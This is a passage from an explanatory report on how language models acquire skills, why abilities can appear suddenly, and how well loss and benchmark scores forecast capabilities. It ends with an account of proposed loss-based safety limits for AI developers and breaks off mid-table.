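The models largely agreed. With a threshold of 80% accuracy, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. The lowest value for any pair was 0.64. Copying came early, followed by changes of case and word form, then translation, and finally harder tasks and combinations. (The description of the method lists nine models, which would make 36 pairs, but the study reports 45. The table of correlations includes a tenth model, Pythia-2.8B, which accounts for the difference, and its 45 entries do average 0.81.)

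The result depends on the fixed threshold. When the researchers instead recorded when a model reached half or four fifths of its own best score on a task, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for some pairs below 0.1. They suggest that a weak model may reach a relative threshold early without being any good at the task, which seems reasonable. But a fixed threshold is also biased, because a task on which every model levels off just above 80% will cross the line late in all of them, even if learning began early. Tasks that a model never mastered were also tied for last place, so the orders for two models could match simply because both failed the same tasks. The study may partly show that the same tasks are hard for different models.

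The study doesn't show that models learn skills in order of frequency, because the researchers did not count how often each skill helps in the training text. Two of the models, Amber and Crystal, came from the same developer but had very different training data. Amber's was mostly ordinary language, while Crystal's had much more code. The orders in which they learned the skills still had a correlation of 0.87. Either the relative frequencies of these basic skills were similar in both datasets, or something besides frequency, such as difficulty, kept the order stable.

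The composite tasks give some evidence that some skills depend on others. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it emerged before one component, and in three it emerged before both. All three involved finding a first letter. The researchers constructed each task from these components, but a model may solve it another way. For instance, it could have seen "RUNNING" in capitals often enough to produce it without a separate step for changing case.

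The researchers also tried to predict when a model would learn a composite task without looking at its scores on that task. They averaged the model's internal activity over prompts it answered correctly to get a list of numbers, called a function vector, that represents the task. They then predicted a held-out task's learning curve by combining the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to those with similar vectors. For 26 composite tasks, the average R² (the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves) was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. An R² of 1 would mean that the two curves have exactly the same shape.

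Knowing how a model learned the simple tasks was not enough to predict how well it would do at combining them. When the researchers used only simple tasks to predict accuracy on the composite ones, the average error rose from about 11 percentage points to 24. For the smallest model, the error grew from 20 points to 30 even though R² improved slightly, from 0.68 to 0.72, because a prediction can match the shape of a curve and still be too high or too low.

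The method can reconstruct how a model learned a task, but it also can't yet forecast an ability that the model still lacks, because it needs prompts that the model has answered correctly.

### Competition between skills

The quanta theory assumes that a skill half as common takes twice as long to learn. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that this relationship depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in a model's parameters. They trained a small network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, not ten times as long as the theory predicts. The network began to improve rapidly at the rarer task only once it had finished learning the common one, a pattern they call the domino effect.

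The simplest optimizer, gradient descent, changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Each skill contributes to the change according to its frequency, so a rare skill improves slowly but steadily. Another optimizer, SignGD, uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. If learning a common skill requires raising a parameter and learning a rare skill requires lowering it, the common skill almost always determines the sign. The rare skill improves little until the common one is nearly learned and its gradient vanishes. After that, the full step goes toward learning the rare skill. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, behaves somewhere between the two.

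Liu and colleagues describe an extreme case, the domino model, in which a network learns skills strictly one after another and each takes equally long. The time to reach the *k*-th skill is then proportional to *k*, while in the quanta theory it is proportional to k^(a+1). In the parity experiment by Michaud and colleagues, a subtask a thousand times rarer than another would take about 140 times as long under the domino model and 1,000 times as long under the quanta theory. The measured figure was about 270. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with different settings of Adam, the best-performing settings also gave results between the two predictions. For language, with *a* near 0.083, the predictions are closer. A skill a thousand times rarer than another would take about 590 times as long under the domino model, compared with 1,000 times under the quanta theory.

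A model would learn skills in strict order of frequency only if each skill were much more common than the next, and this stops being true far down the list. With *a* = 0.083, the millionth quantum is only about 11% more common than the 1,100,000th, so a small difference in difficulty could reverse the order in which they are learned. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, skills were learned sharply and one after another mainly for the first few skills and when frequencies fell steeply. Other skills improved more smoothly and at overlapping times.

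A less extreme version, the resource model, shows how skills can be learned in order of frequency without being discrete. Each skill gets a share of every training step in proportion to its frequency times the amount still to learn. If *pᵢ* is the frequency of skill *i* and *uᵢ* is its unlearned part, then in this model uᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is the same for every skill at any given time. When one skill is 99% learned, a skill one-tenth as frequent is already about 37% learned. The more common skill is still learned first, but an evaluator could measure progress on the rarer one long before it was fully learned.

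Skills can also interfere with each other when a model has too little capacity for all of them. In another simulation, Liu and colleagues represented each skill as a direction in parameter space and included more skills than dimensions, so some directions had to overlap. Skills pointing the same way helped each other, while some that pointed against a common skill ended up worse than random guessing. Sacrificing the rarer skill this way would lower the average loss, however important that skill was. With Lion, a more recent optimizer, the simulated model learned some rare skills while failing at some more common ones, and which skills it learned depended partly on chance.

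Despite such interactions, a theory that treats skills as independent can sometimes work well. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) found that one such theory predicted when a two-layer network would learn parity tasks, even though nothing in the network keeps the skills separate. They suggest that because skill frequencies follow a power law, the network learns different skills at very different times, so the skills have little chance to interact. This explanation applies to skills that don't build on one another.

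### Skills that depend on other skills

Many skills build on others, and Liu and colleagues isolated this effect in a second parity experiment. They trained a network on three tasks at once: telling whether the number of 1s was odd or even in the first two bits of a string, in the next two, and in all four. The third answer follows from the first two, and the network started to learn the third task quickly just after it had mastered the others.

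The third task might have come last only because it was harder. To check, the researchers replaced it with the parity of four different bits, which was equally frequent and equally hard to learn from scratch but unrelated to the first two tasks. The network learned this version much later than the original, so the difference came from the prerequisites. In simulations with the resource model, the researchers made the first skill in a chain the rarest and the last the most common, and the model still learned them in the order of the chain.

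Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark studied whether a network can learn a narrow skill by itself. On an artificial task whose skills formed a hierarchy, they found that the network sometimes had to train on a wide range of data to learn one particular skill. The broader data included examples of the easier skills it depended on, and learning those first made the harder one much faster to learn. If language has the same structure, counting only the tokens that a skill directly helps predict will leave out much of the data needed to learn it. Two equally rare skills could then appear at very different stages of training, depending on how much other text helps the model learn their prerequisites.

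*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) makes prerequisites a formal requirement. In that theory, skills come in levels, and a model acquires a higher-level skill only if it has all the necessary lower-level skills and has learned at least one concept associated with the new one. Minniti and colleagues use a more flexible rule that combines prerequisites with frequency. The time needed to learn a quantum *q*, given the set *I* of quanta already learned, is proportional to

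κ_q(I) / p_q

where p_q is the share of examples that require the quantum and κ_q(I) is its difficulty for a model that already has *I*. They give the example of learning to compute x⁸. This may be hard to learn directly, but a network that has learned squaring can do it by squaring three times. If a prerequisite makes a skill 20 times easier, the skill can overtake an otherwise equally difficult one that is ten times as common.

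When all tasks were equally difficult, frequency was a fairly good predictor of the order in which the network learned them. Across the 64 separate parity tasks, the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, so frequency did not fully determine the order even on data built to suit the theory.

Prerequisites did not determine the order of learning either. In a further experiment, each composite task combined the answer to a simpler "parent" task with a new parity. When the composite tasks were 1.1 times as frequent as their parents, the network learned the parents first. When they were five times as frequent, it learned most of the composite tasks first, apparently by finding a way to solve them directly. Only the mix of data had changed. A model may therefore be able to learn a skill without first learning what a person would consider its prerequisites.

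Minniti and colleagues also looked for quanta in a small language model that learned to write numbers in words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. They found 13 candidates in its training history, using a search with no built-in preference for frequency. In a finer breakdown into 22 candidates, those the model learned later tended to be less frequent and to involve more of the network, as the rule predicts. But number names follow a short, known set of rules, and they have not tried the method on ordinary text.

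### How much notice would each account give?

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the next model will be able to find exploitable flaws in software. If skills are discrete, independent and ordered by frequency, the evaluator can't tell from the current model's score of zero whether the skill is about to appear. If skills were instead learned in a strict domino sequence, with each starting once the one before it was complete, an evaluator who knew the sequence would have some warning.

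If the smooth account or the resource model is right, the current model should already have a weak version of the ability, which a sufficiently sensitive test could measure and track from one model to the next. Gokhale's account is the least favourable for this kind of tracking, because a network can stay at a barrier for a long time with little visible progress and then improve on many inputs at once.

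Dependencies between skills offer another kind of warning, even if the final step is sudden. Finding flaws in a program may require a model to follow how the program uses memory and to work out which inputs reach a particular line of code. Both skills are useful for ordinary programming, so they are probably more common in the training text, and evaluators can test for them while the complete ability is still at zero. If these skills appeared, evaluators would have a reason to test the complete ability more often. The warning might be short, since performance on the dependent parity task in the experiment by Liu and colleagues began to rise rapidly almost as soon as the model had learned the prerequisites.

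The absence of a prerequisite is weaker evidence that a model lacks the skill built on it. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, 22 of the 76 composite cases emerged before at least one of their supposed components. The network that Minniti and colleagues trained skipped most of the parent tasks when the composite tasks were common enough in the data. A model that can't yet follow a program's use of memory might still find some flaws by recognizing patterns it has seen in other code.

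## Why can a complex ability appear suddenly when its parts improve slowly?

Many consequential abilities require a series of steps, and one wrong step can ruin the whole attempt. To break into a computer system, for instance, a program may have to find a flaw, reach it and exploit it without crashing anything. A model can therefore go from almost always failing at such a task to usually succeeding while each step becomes only a little more reliable.

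### The arithmetic of chains

Suppose that a task has *L* steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it completes the task is

P(success) = p^L

For a 20-step task, raising *p*, the chance of getting each step right, from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing the whole task from 12% to 82%. With more steps, the completion rate stays near zero until *p* is higher, then rises more steeply.

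| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Success passes one half when the error rate per step falls to about 0.69/*L*, which is 3.4% for 20 steps and 0.7% for 100.

The steps in real tasks are rarely independent, and mistakes often cluster in hard problems. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of the problems and 80% of the steps right on the other half. Its average reliability is 90% per step, but it completes 51% of 20-step tasks, compared with 12% if mistakes were independent and equally likely at every step. A model that corrects its own mistakes also succeeds more often than its initial reliability would predict. If it corrects half of them, its reliability per step rises from 90% to 95%, and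 its success rate on 20-step tasks roughly triples, from 12% to 36%.

One weak step has the opposite effect. A model that always fails the seventh of 20 steps and never fails any other has an average reliability of 95%, yet it never finishes. Measured reliability can also mislead because an early mistake may cause errors in later steps. Those errors lower the average per step but don't change the outcome, since the attempt has already failed. The formula therefore explains the shape of a curve better than it predicts a particular success rate.

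### Are the jumps in the models or in the scoring?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), the best-known catalogue of sudden abilities, Wei, Tay and colleagues stressed that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models. On short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suspected its design was at fault, but Google later beat chance with PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters.

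Wei and colleagues already suspected that all-or-nothing scoring could make a series of small improvements look like a jump. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were still near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose a category.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. They applied the chain formula, treating each token of an answer as a step. If the loss on each token is ℓ, the model gives the right token a probability of e^(−ℓ), and the chance of getting all *L* tokens right is about e^(−Lℓ). As the loss falls from 0.2 to 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, accuracy on a 20-token answer rises from 2% to 14%, 37% and 61%.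 They acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent and that the error rate isn't constant, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

They tested this by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest model size. The researchers then scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed, added or deleted to correct an answer. On that measure, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the small models scored above chance. The original tests had too few problems to distinguish a low success rate from zero.

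For other models, the researchers relied on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, though this may partly reflect how many tests used them. One metric gives credit only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared. They also made smoothly improving image classifiers appear to gain an ability suddenly by giving them credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

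This is good evidence that scoring produces some jumps, but not that it produces all of them, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly allow that some may be real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists several tasks on which performance stays discontinuous, including translation from French to English. It also criticizes the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total improvement by the size of a typical step. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of only 8.5, below the cut-off, despite the large final jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that improvement on MMLU still began at a threshold when measured by the Brier score. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous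 measures, including word length, shifted abruptly together, which a scoring threshold would not explain. The chapter on the subject in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

Even when a graded score shows smooth improvement, the ability may still appear suddenly in practice. Wei argues in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want exact success. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is not much more useful than a wilder guess. The same applies to an attack program that is correct except for one memory address. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory, compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jumps grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025)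 also points out that the right measure depends on what counts as mastering the task.

A graded score may still let an evaluator predict a sudden improvement. If reliability per step has risen from 80% to 85% to 90% over three models, an evaluator might expect 95% from the next one and therefore 36% success on a 20-step task, up from 12%. But small errors in the forecast grow with the length of the task. If the evaluator forecasts 97% and the true figure is 96% or 98%, success on a 100-step task will be 2% or 13%, instead of the expected 5%. The evaluator also needs to know the steps. *Emergent abilities and grokking* warns that people often can't break a task into simpler predictable parts before someone has solved it.

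### The same training can produce different abilities

The evidence in this debate usually comes from one model of each size. Training the same model twice produces two slightly different models, because training starts from random parameters and often takes the data in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that the seed can determine whether a model gains an ability at all.

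In one study, researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the networks formed two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded and the average accuracy rose gradually for the most part, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained only one network of each size could have seen either a sudden breakthrough or a steady climb, depending on the seeds.

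There was also a real threshold at three layers. Networks with fewer layers never learned to handle the longer numbers, and at three layers a group of successful runs suddenly appeared. A single run would usually make the threshold look larger, because most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. The runs still split into successful and unsuccessful groups when the researchers replaced exact scoring with the loss on the worst-predicted token, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created the split.

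Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a small existing model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and replaced part of its final layers with random numbers. They then retrained it on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this with 80 seeds. When MMLU made up 5% of the text, nearly every model scored close to zero because it could not answer in the required format. At 10%, some models still scored near zero, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored at least 25%. A model three times as large consistently reached that score when MMLU made up 10% of the text.

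The loss on the MMLU answers also split into groups, but the distribution of average training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak, so it didn't show that some models had learned the format and others hadn't. Using the format is a trivial ability, though, and retraining a damaged model may not be much like training a new one.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models that had not been damaged in this way. The models came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained with ten seeds. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some smaller models never did. The training step at which a model learned the task varied by seed, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

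The researchers traced the change to attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens a model draws on. To continue a repeated sequence, a model needs one head that attends to the previous token and another that locates the token to copy. Baherwani and colleagues compared a model's last saved copy that failed with its first that succeeded. They recovered most of the improvement by transferring the attention patterns of 16 heads from the successful copy to the earlier one. In these models, the parts themselves changed abruptly, and the ability appeared when the necessary parts were in place, much as the quanta theory predicts.

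The probability of the right token stayed very small before it rose sharply. This alone is weak evidence of an internal jump, because a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand looks flat on a graph with a linear scale. The transferred patterns are better evidence because they change how the model works, not just how it is scored. However, the tasks are very simple, and it isn't known how much the random seed matters for a complex ability in a frontier model, which a developer usually trains only once.

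### A theory of combined skills

Many tasks require several skills at once rather than a chain of steps. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) discuss a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader has to know how pronouns work, what "because" implies, and what councils and demonstrations are like.

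The theory treats ordinary writing as a random mixture of skills:

- Each piece of text, from a paragraph to a few pages long, requires *k* skills, drawn at random from a very long list.
- Multiple-choice questions, such as who feared violence, can test whether a model understands the text.
- The model's average loss on those questions closely tracks its reducible loss on ordinary text.

A model's competence at a skill is the share of texts requiring that skill on which the model answers correctly. Its competence at a combination of skills is the same share for texts that require all of them. Unlike the quanta theory, this theory allows a model to have a skill to any degree. It takes the scaling laws as given and works without specifying what the skills are or how a model learns them.

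A low average error could in principle hide complete failure at many skills, if the mistakes fell on exactly the texts that needed them. Random mixing makes this unlikely. A text that needs one skill also needs *k* − 1 others, so a small set of failed texts can't contain most of the texts for a large share of the skills. If the model fails on a share θ of all texts, then for at least a share 1 − α of the skills it fails on at most βθ of the relevant texts, for any α and β (with β > 1 and αβ < 1) that satisfy

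H(θ) < kθ × D(αβ ‖ α)

Here H(θ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability θ, and D(q ‖ α) = q log(q/α) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − α)) measures how much a coin with probability q differs from one with probability α. If each text uses eight skills and failures occur on 10% of texts, then at least 80% of the skills have a failure rate of at most 31%. If failures occur on 5% of texts, that limit falls to 17%.

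The main scaling claim is that if the reducible loss falls to 1/*m* of its former value, the theory guarantees the same competence at combinations of *m* skills as it previously guaranteed at single skills. The proof joins texts into groups of *m*. Each group has *m* times as many chances of containing a mistake as a single text, but the lower loss cancels this out. Each group also requires *k* random combinations of *m* skills. The original theorem then applies, with combinations in place of skills.

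Under a widely used scaling law, training a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much text roughly halves its reducible loss. If a model is good at single skills, a model ten times larger should therefore be as good at pairs of skills, one a hundred times larger at sets of four, and one a thousand times larger at sets of eight. Arora and Goyal call this steady progress "slow emergence", but the number of combinations grows enormously. A list of 10,000 skills contains about 2.5 × 10²⁷ sets of eight. Ten trillion tokens of training text could include only a tiny fraction of them, so a model that can handle most of these sets must combine skills in ways it has never seen.

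The guarantee has gaps where critical capabilities may lie. In the example above, up to 20% of the skills are exempt from it. The general version of the theorem weights skills by how often texts call for them, so the exempt 20% could include every rare skill. The theory also can't predict how fast the loss will fall within a particular field, such as mathematics or code. It covers only text like the training data, so if people hardly ever combine two skills in writing, the guarantee can hold whether a model is good or bad at that combination.

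### Testing combinations with Skill-Mix

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests such combinations. It uses 101 language skills described on Wikipedia, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each problem, the model being tested gets a random topic and *k* random skills, and must write a short text about the topic that shows every skill in at most *k* − 1 sentences. A strong language model grades the text, awarding one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. The researchers checked samples of the grades by hand.

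With five skills and a topic there are 7.9 billion possible problems, so a model can't have memorized many of the answers. For a harder version without the most common skills, Yu and colleagues estimated how often each skill and topic appears in a large collection of web text, and concluded that at most 7% of the five-skill problems could have a matching passage there. GPT-4, then the strongest model, got full marks on 12%, so more than a third of its successes must have combined skills and a topic in a new way. With six skills, at most 0.1% of problems could have a matching passage, and GPT-4 got full marks on 8%. The estimate assumes that skills appear in text independently of each other, which the researchers checked only for pairs.

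GPT-4's results on the original version show how a graded score and an all-or-nothing score can differ. The table's third column gives the result of applying the chain formula to the second column, as if each skill were an independent step.

| Skills requested | Average share of skills shown | Chain formula | Texts showing every skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 92% | 97% |
| 3 | 88% | 68% | 70% |
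| 4 | 88% | 60% | 55% |
| 5 | 86% | 47% | 38% |
| 6 | 84% | 35% | 29% |

The share of skills shown barely fell from three skills to six, while the share of complete successes fell by more than half. The formula is a fairly good but rough fit, since the researchers counted the best of three attempts on each measure. GPT-4 also graded its own work here. The other grader, LLaMA-2, generally gave higher marks and favored models from its own family.

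The formula fails badly if its inputs come from separate tests of each skill. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a smaller model, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, on texts that GPT-4 had written to show one, two or three skills. The table shows how often the model earned full marks on 48 skills, including reasoning and common sense, that it had seen only one at a time or not at all in this training.

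| Fine-tuning texts | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% |
| Single skills | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% |
| Single skills and pairs | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% |
| Single skills, pairs and triples | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% |

Training on single skills nearly doubled the model's success at using one skill but hardly changed its success with three. Given 87% success on single skills, the chain formula would predict 66% on triples, but the model reached only 5%. Fitting three skills into two sentences is harder than giving each its own sentence, and the model also seems to have lacked the ability to combine them. It then learned some of this ability from examples that combined other skills, all literary or rhetorical. Adding triples to the training raised its success with three skills by 12 percentage points and with one skill by only 1 point.

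### What an average of separate skills leaves out

An average depends on the sum of a model's competences, but the chance of success at a task that requires all of them depends on something closer to their product. Suppose that an attack on a computer system requires five skills. If a model has 80% competence at each, its average is 80% and the chain formula gives a 33% chance of success. A model with 100% competence at four of the skills and 0% at the fifth has the same average but no chance of success. If all five competences rise from 60% to 90%, the average rises by half, while the chance of success rises more than sevenfold, from 8% to 59%.

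Besides the average, an evaluation therefore needs at least the score on the weakest part, since a single missing skill can block the rest. It also needs a test of the parts working together, because the LLaMA-2 experiment shows that separate tests may reveal little about a combination.

A test that combines several skills can give partial credit, and so may reveal progress before the first complete success. When Zhao, Kaur and colleagues trained a model on single skills, its rate of full marks on combinations of three skills rose only from 4% to 5%, but the average share of the three skills that it showed rose from 42% to 54%. After training on pairs as well, that share reached 68% and the rate of full marks reached 25%. An evaluator who recorded only complete successes would have missed the earlier gain. Evaluators of software attacks could similarly record how far each attempt got, which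 could serve as a warning sign.

Evaluators still have to choose which combinations to test. The 101 Skill-Mix skills alone form 79 million sets of five. A few hundred randomly chosen problems are enough to estimate the average success rate across these sets, but if one particular set were dangerous, the sample would almost certainly leave it out.

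## How well does loss predict what a model can do?

Among models with the same design and training data, pretraining loss closely tracks average test scores, but it doesn't show which particular abilities a model has gained. This limits its use as an early warning, even though a developer can measure it before post-training begins and without choosing which combinations of skills to test. Pretraining loss also leaves out whatever post-training adds.

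### Models with equal loss tend to score alike

A developer can reach the same loss with a small model trained on a lot of text or a larger one trained on less, but the two models may not be equally good at any particular task. The chance that a model answers a question correctly depends on its loss on the tokens of the correct answer. The reported loss is an average over a large collection of documents, some of which the model predicts much better than others.

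*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested whether average loss is still informative. The researchers trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all with the same design, token vocabulary and mixture of English and Chinese text. They gave the models 12 tests, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension, school and professional exams, and mathematical word problems.

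Models of different sizes got about the same scores when their loss was equal. The researchers tested three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, after every 43 billion tokens of training. On each test, all three models' results fell on a single curve. The rank correlation between loss and score on a general-knowledge quiz was −0.996. Published results for Meta's LLaMA models also followed a common curve, except for the largest model during the first tenth of its training.

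On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were two exams (MMLU and a Chinese counterpart), a set of mathematical word problems, and its Chinese translation. The researchers think these tests had a threshold because they were harder. A reading test with the same multiple-choice format as MMLU showed no threshold.

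These results depend on the controlled conditions. Every model learned from the same mixture of text, which contained each skill in the same proportion, so models with the same loss had reached a similar stage of learning. If a developer trains a model on a mixture with more computer code, it may be good at different things from another model with the same loss. The threshold of 2.2 also applies only to this experiment. OpenAI, for example, measures loss on its own code, where even GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99.

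### From a probability to a test score

Before training a large model, developers often forecast its test score in two steps. They predict the loss, or the probability of the right answers, from the amount of computation, then convert that prediction into a score. Meta did this for Llama 3. The conversion is the difficult part. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces where it goes wrong on multiple-choice tests.

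To score a multiple-choice question, the evaluator takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could have written, and converts it to an ordinary probability. The evaluator then rescales the probabilities of the listed answers to add up to 1, ignoring all other outputs. The model gets a point if the right answer has the highest probability.

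Predicting a model's score on a multiple-choice question requires predicting the probabilities it gives to particular wrong answers as well as to the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the three wrong ones 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%. The right answer has half of the total, so the model scores a point. A larger model gives the right answer 4%, but the first wrong answer now gets 5%, while the other two stay at 0.5%. The right answer's probability has doubled, as a scaling law might predict, but its share of the total has fallen to 40% and the model loses the point.

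The researchers measured this effect in five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and the computation used to train them. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the right answer's probability. When the score compared the right answer only with the other options, the share fell to about 40%. It fell further when they marked answers simply as right or wrong. The Brier score, a graded measure, didn't restore the correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

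These correlations are for single questions. Averages are easier to predict, but they give less information about any one ability. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Gadre and others that found clearer trends after pooling dozens of benchmarks. Similarly, OpenAI successfully predicted GPT-4's average result on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but found that performance on individual problems could get worse as models grew.

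Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left loss out of the forecast altogether. Earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Lourie and colleagues, had described the scaling of test scores as noisy and unreliable. The researchers, at Apple, carried out 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters and found that a simple formula fitted 12 common benchmarks:

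−ln Q = A / C^α

Here *Q* is the share of questions answered correctly, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. *C* is the amount of computation, and *A* and *α* are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The formula assumes a fixed ratio of training text to model size and produces an S-shaped curve. For example, if a tenfold increase in computation raises a score from 40% to 60%, the next tenfold increase should raise it to 75%, and the one after that to 85%. A model with a tenth of the computation of the one that scored 40% should score 19%, and one with a hundredth should score 5%.

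The researchers fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on mathematical word problems. This direct method also extrapolated better than the two-stage one, in which errors from each stage add up.

This is good evidence that benchmark averages can be predictable over a moderate range. But the researchers fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. So it can predict how an ability will improve once it is visible, but not when an ability that still scores zero will appear. The formula can also leave out loss only if the training method stays the same. If a developer finds a method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the computation, the constants no longer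 apply.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's loss history and proposed that AI developers use loss to set common limits. He describes pretraining as training a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. In his view, most other techniques in AI use the intelligence that pretraining creates. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) lists the levels of loss at which Pachocki says major abilities appeared. The last column of the table converts each level into the typical probability that a model gave to the right next token (the geometric mean, e^(−loss)).

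| Loss on OpenAI's code | Ability | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| below 0.8 | Major advances in computer security and mathematics | 45% or more |
| about 0.76 | Solving a series of long-open mathematical problems | 47% |

Under the proposal, each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it had reached some milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models. Pachocki considers this urgent because AI has begun to contribute ideas for better pretraining. 杨 reports that Pachocki thinks a rapid series of breakthroughs could come as early as 2027, and that safety work would probably not keep up.

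As a predictor of capabilities, loss stays useful for longer than any single benchmark. It might also give developers early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test, and they can measure it before they start reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own.

Pachocki also concedes several weaknesses. Developers measure loss on different texts, so their results are hard to compare, and loss doesn't correspond directly to any real task. Step-by-step reasoning can greatly improve a model's performance without lowering its loss. Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach. OpenAI's latest released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has 0.732. If the floor is 0.3, the unreleased model closed 6% of the gap between Astra's loss and the floor, but if the floor is 0.6, it closed 18%. Close to the floor, a small fall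 in loss could bring a large gain in ability.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's Chinese account of the reply, describes them in detail.

Kaplan does prefer loss to training computation, the measure current laws use. Better methods now contribute so much to progress that a model's loss is a much better guide to its ability than the computation used to train it. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Laws in California and New York use that number as the threshold for frontier models.

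**Loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning.** The table shows the two companies' losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. The losses are on different scales, so they can only be compared between models from the same company.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
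| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
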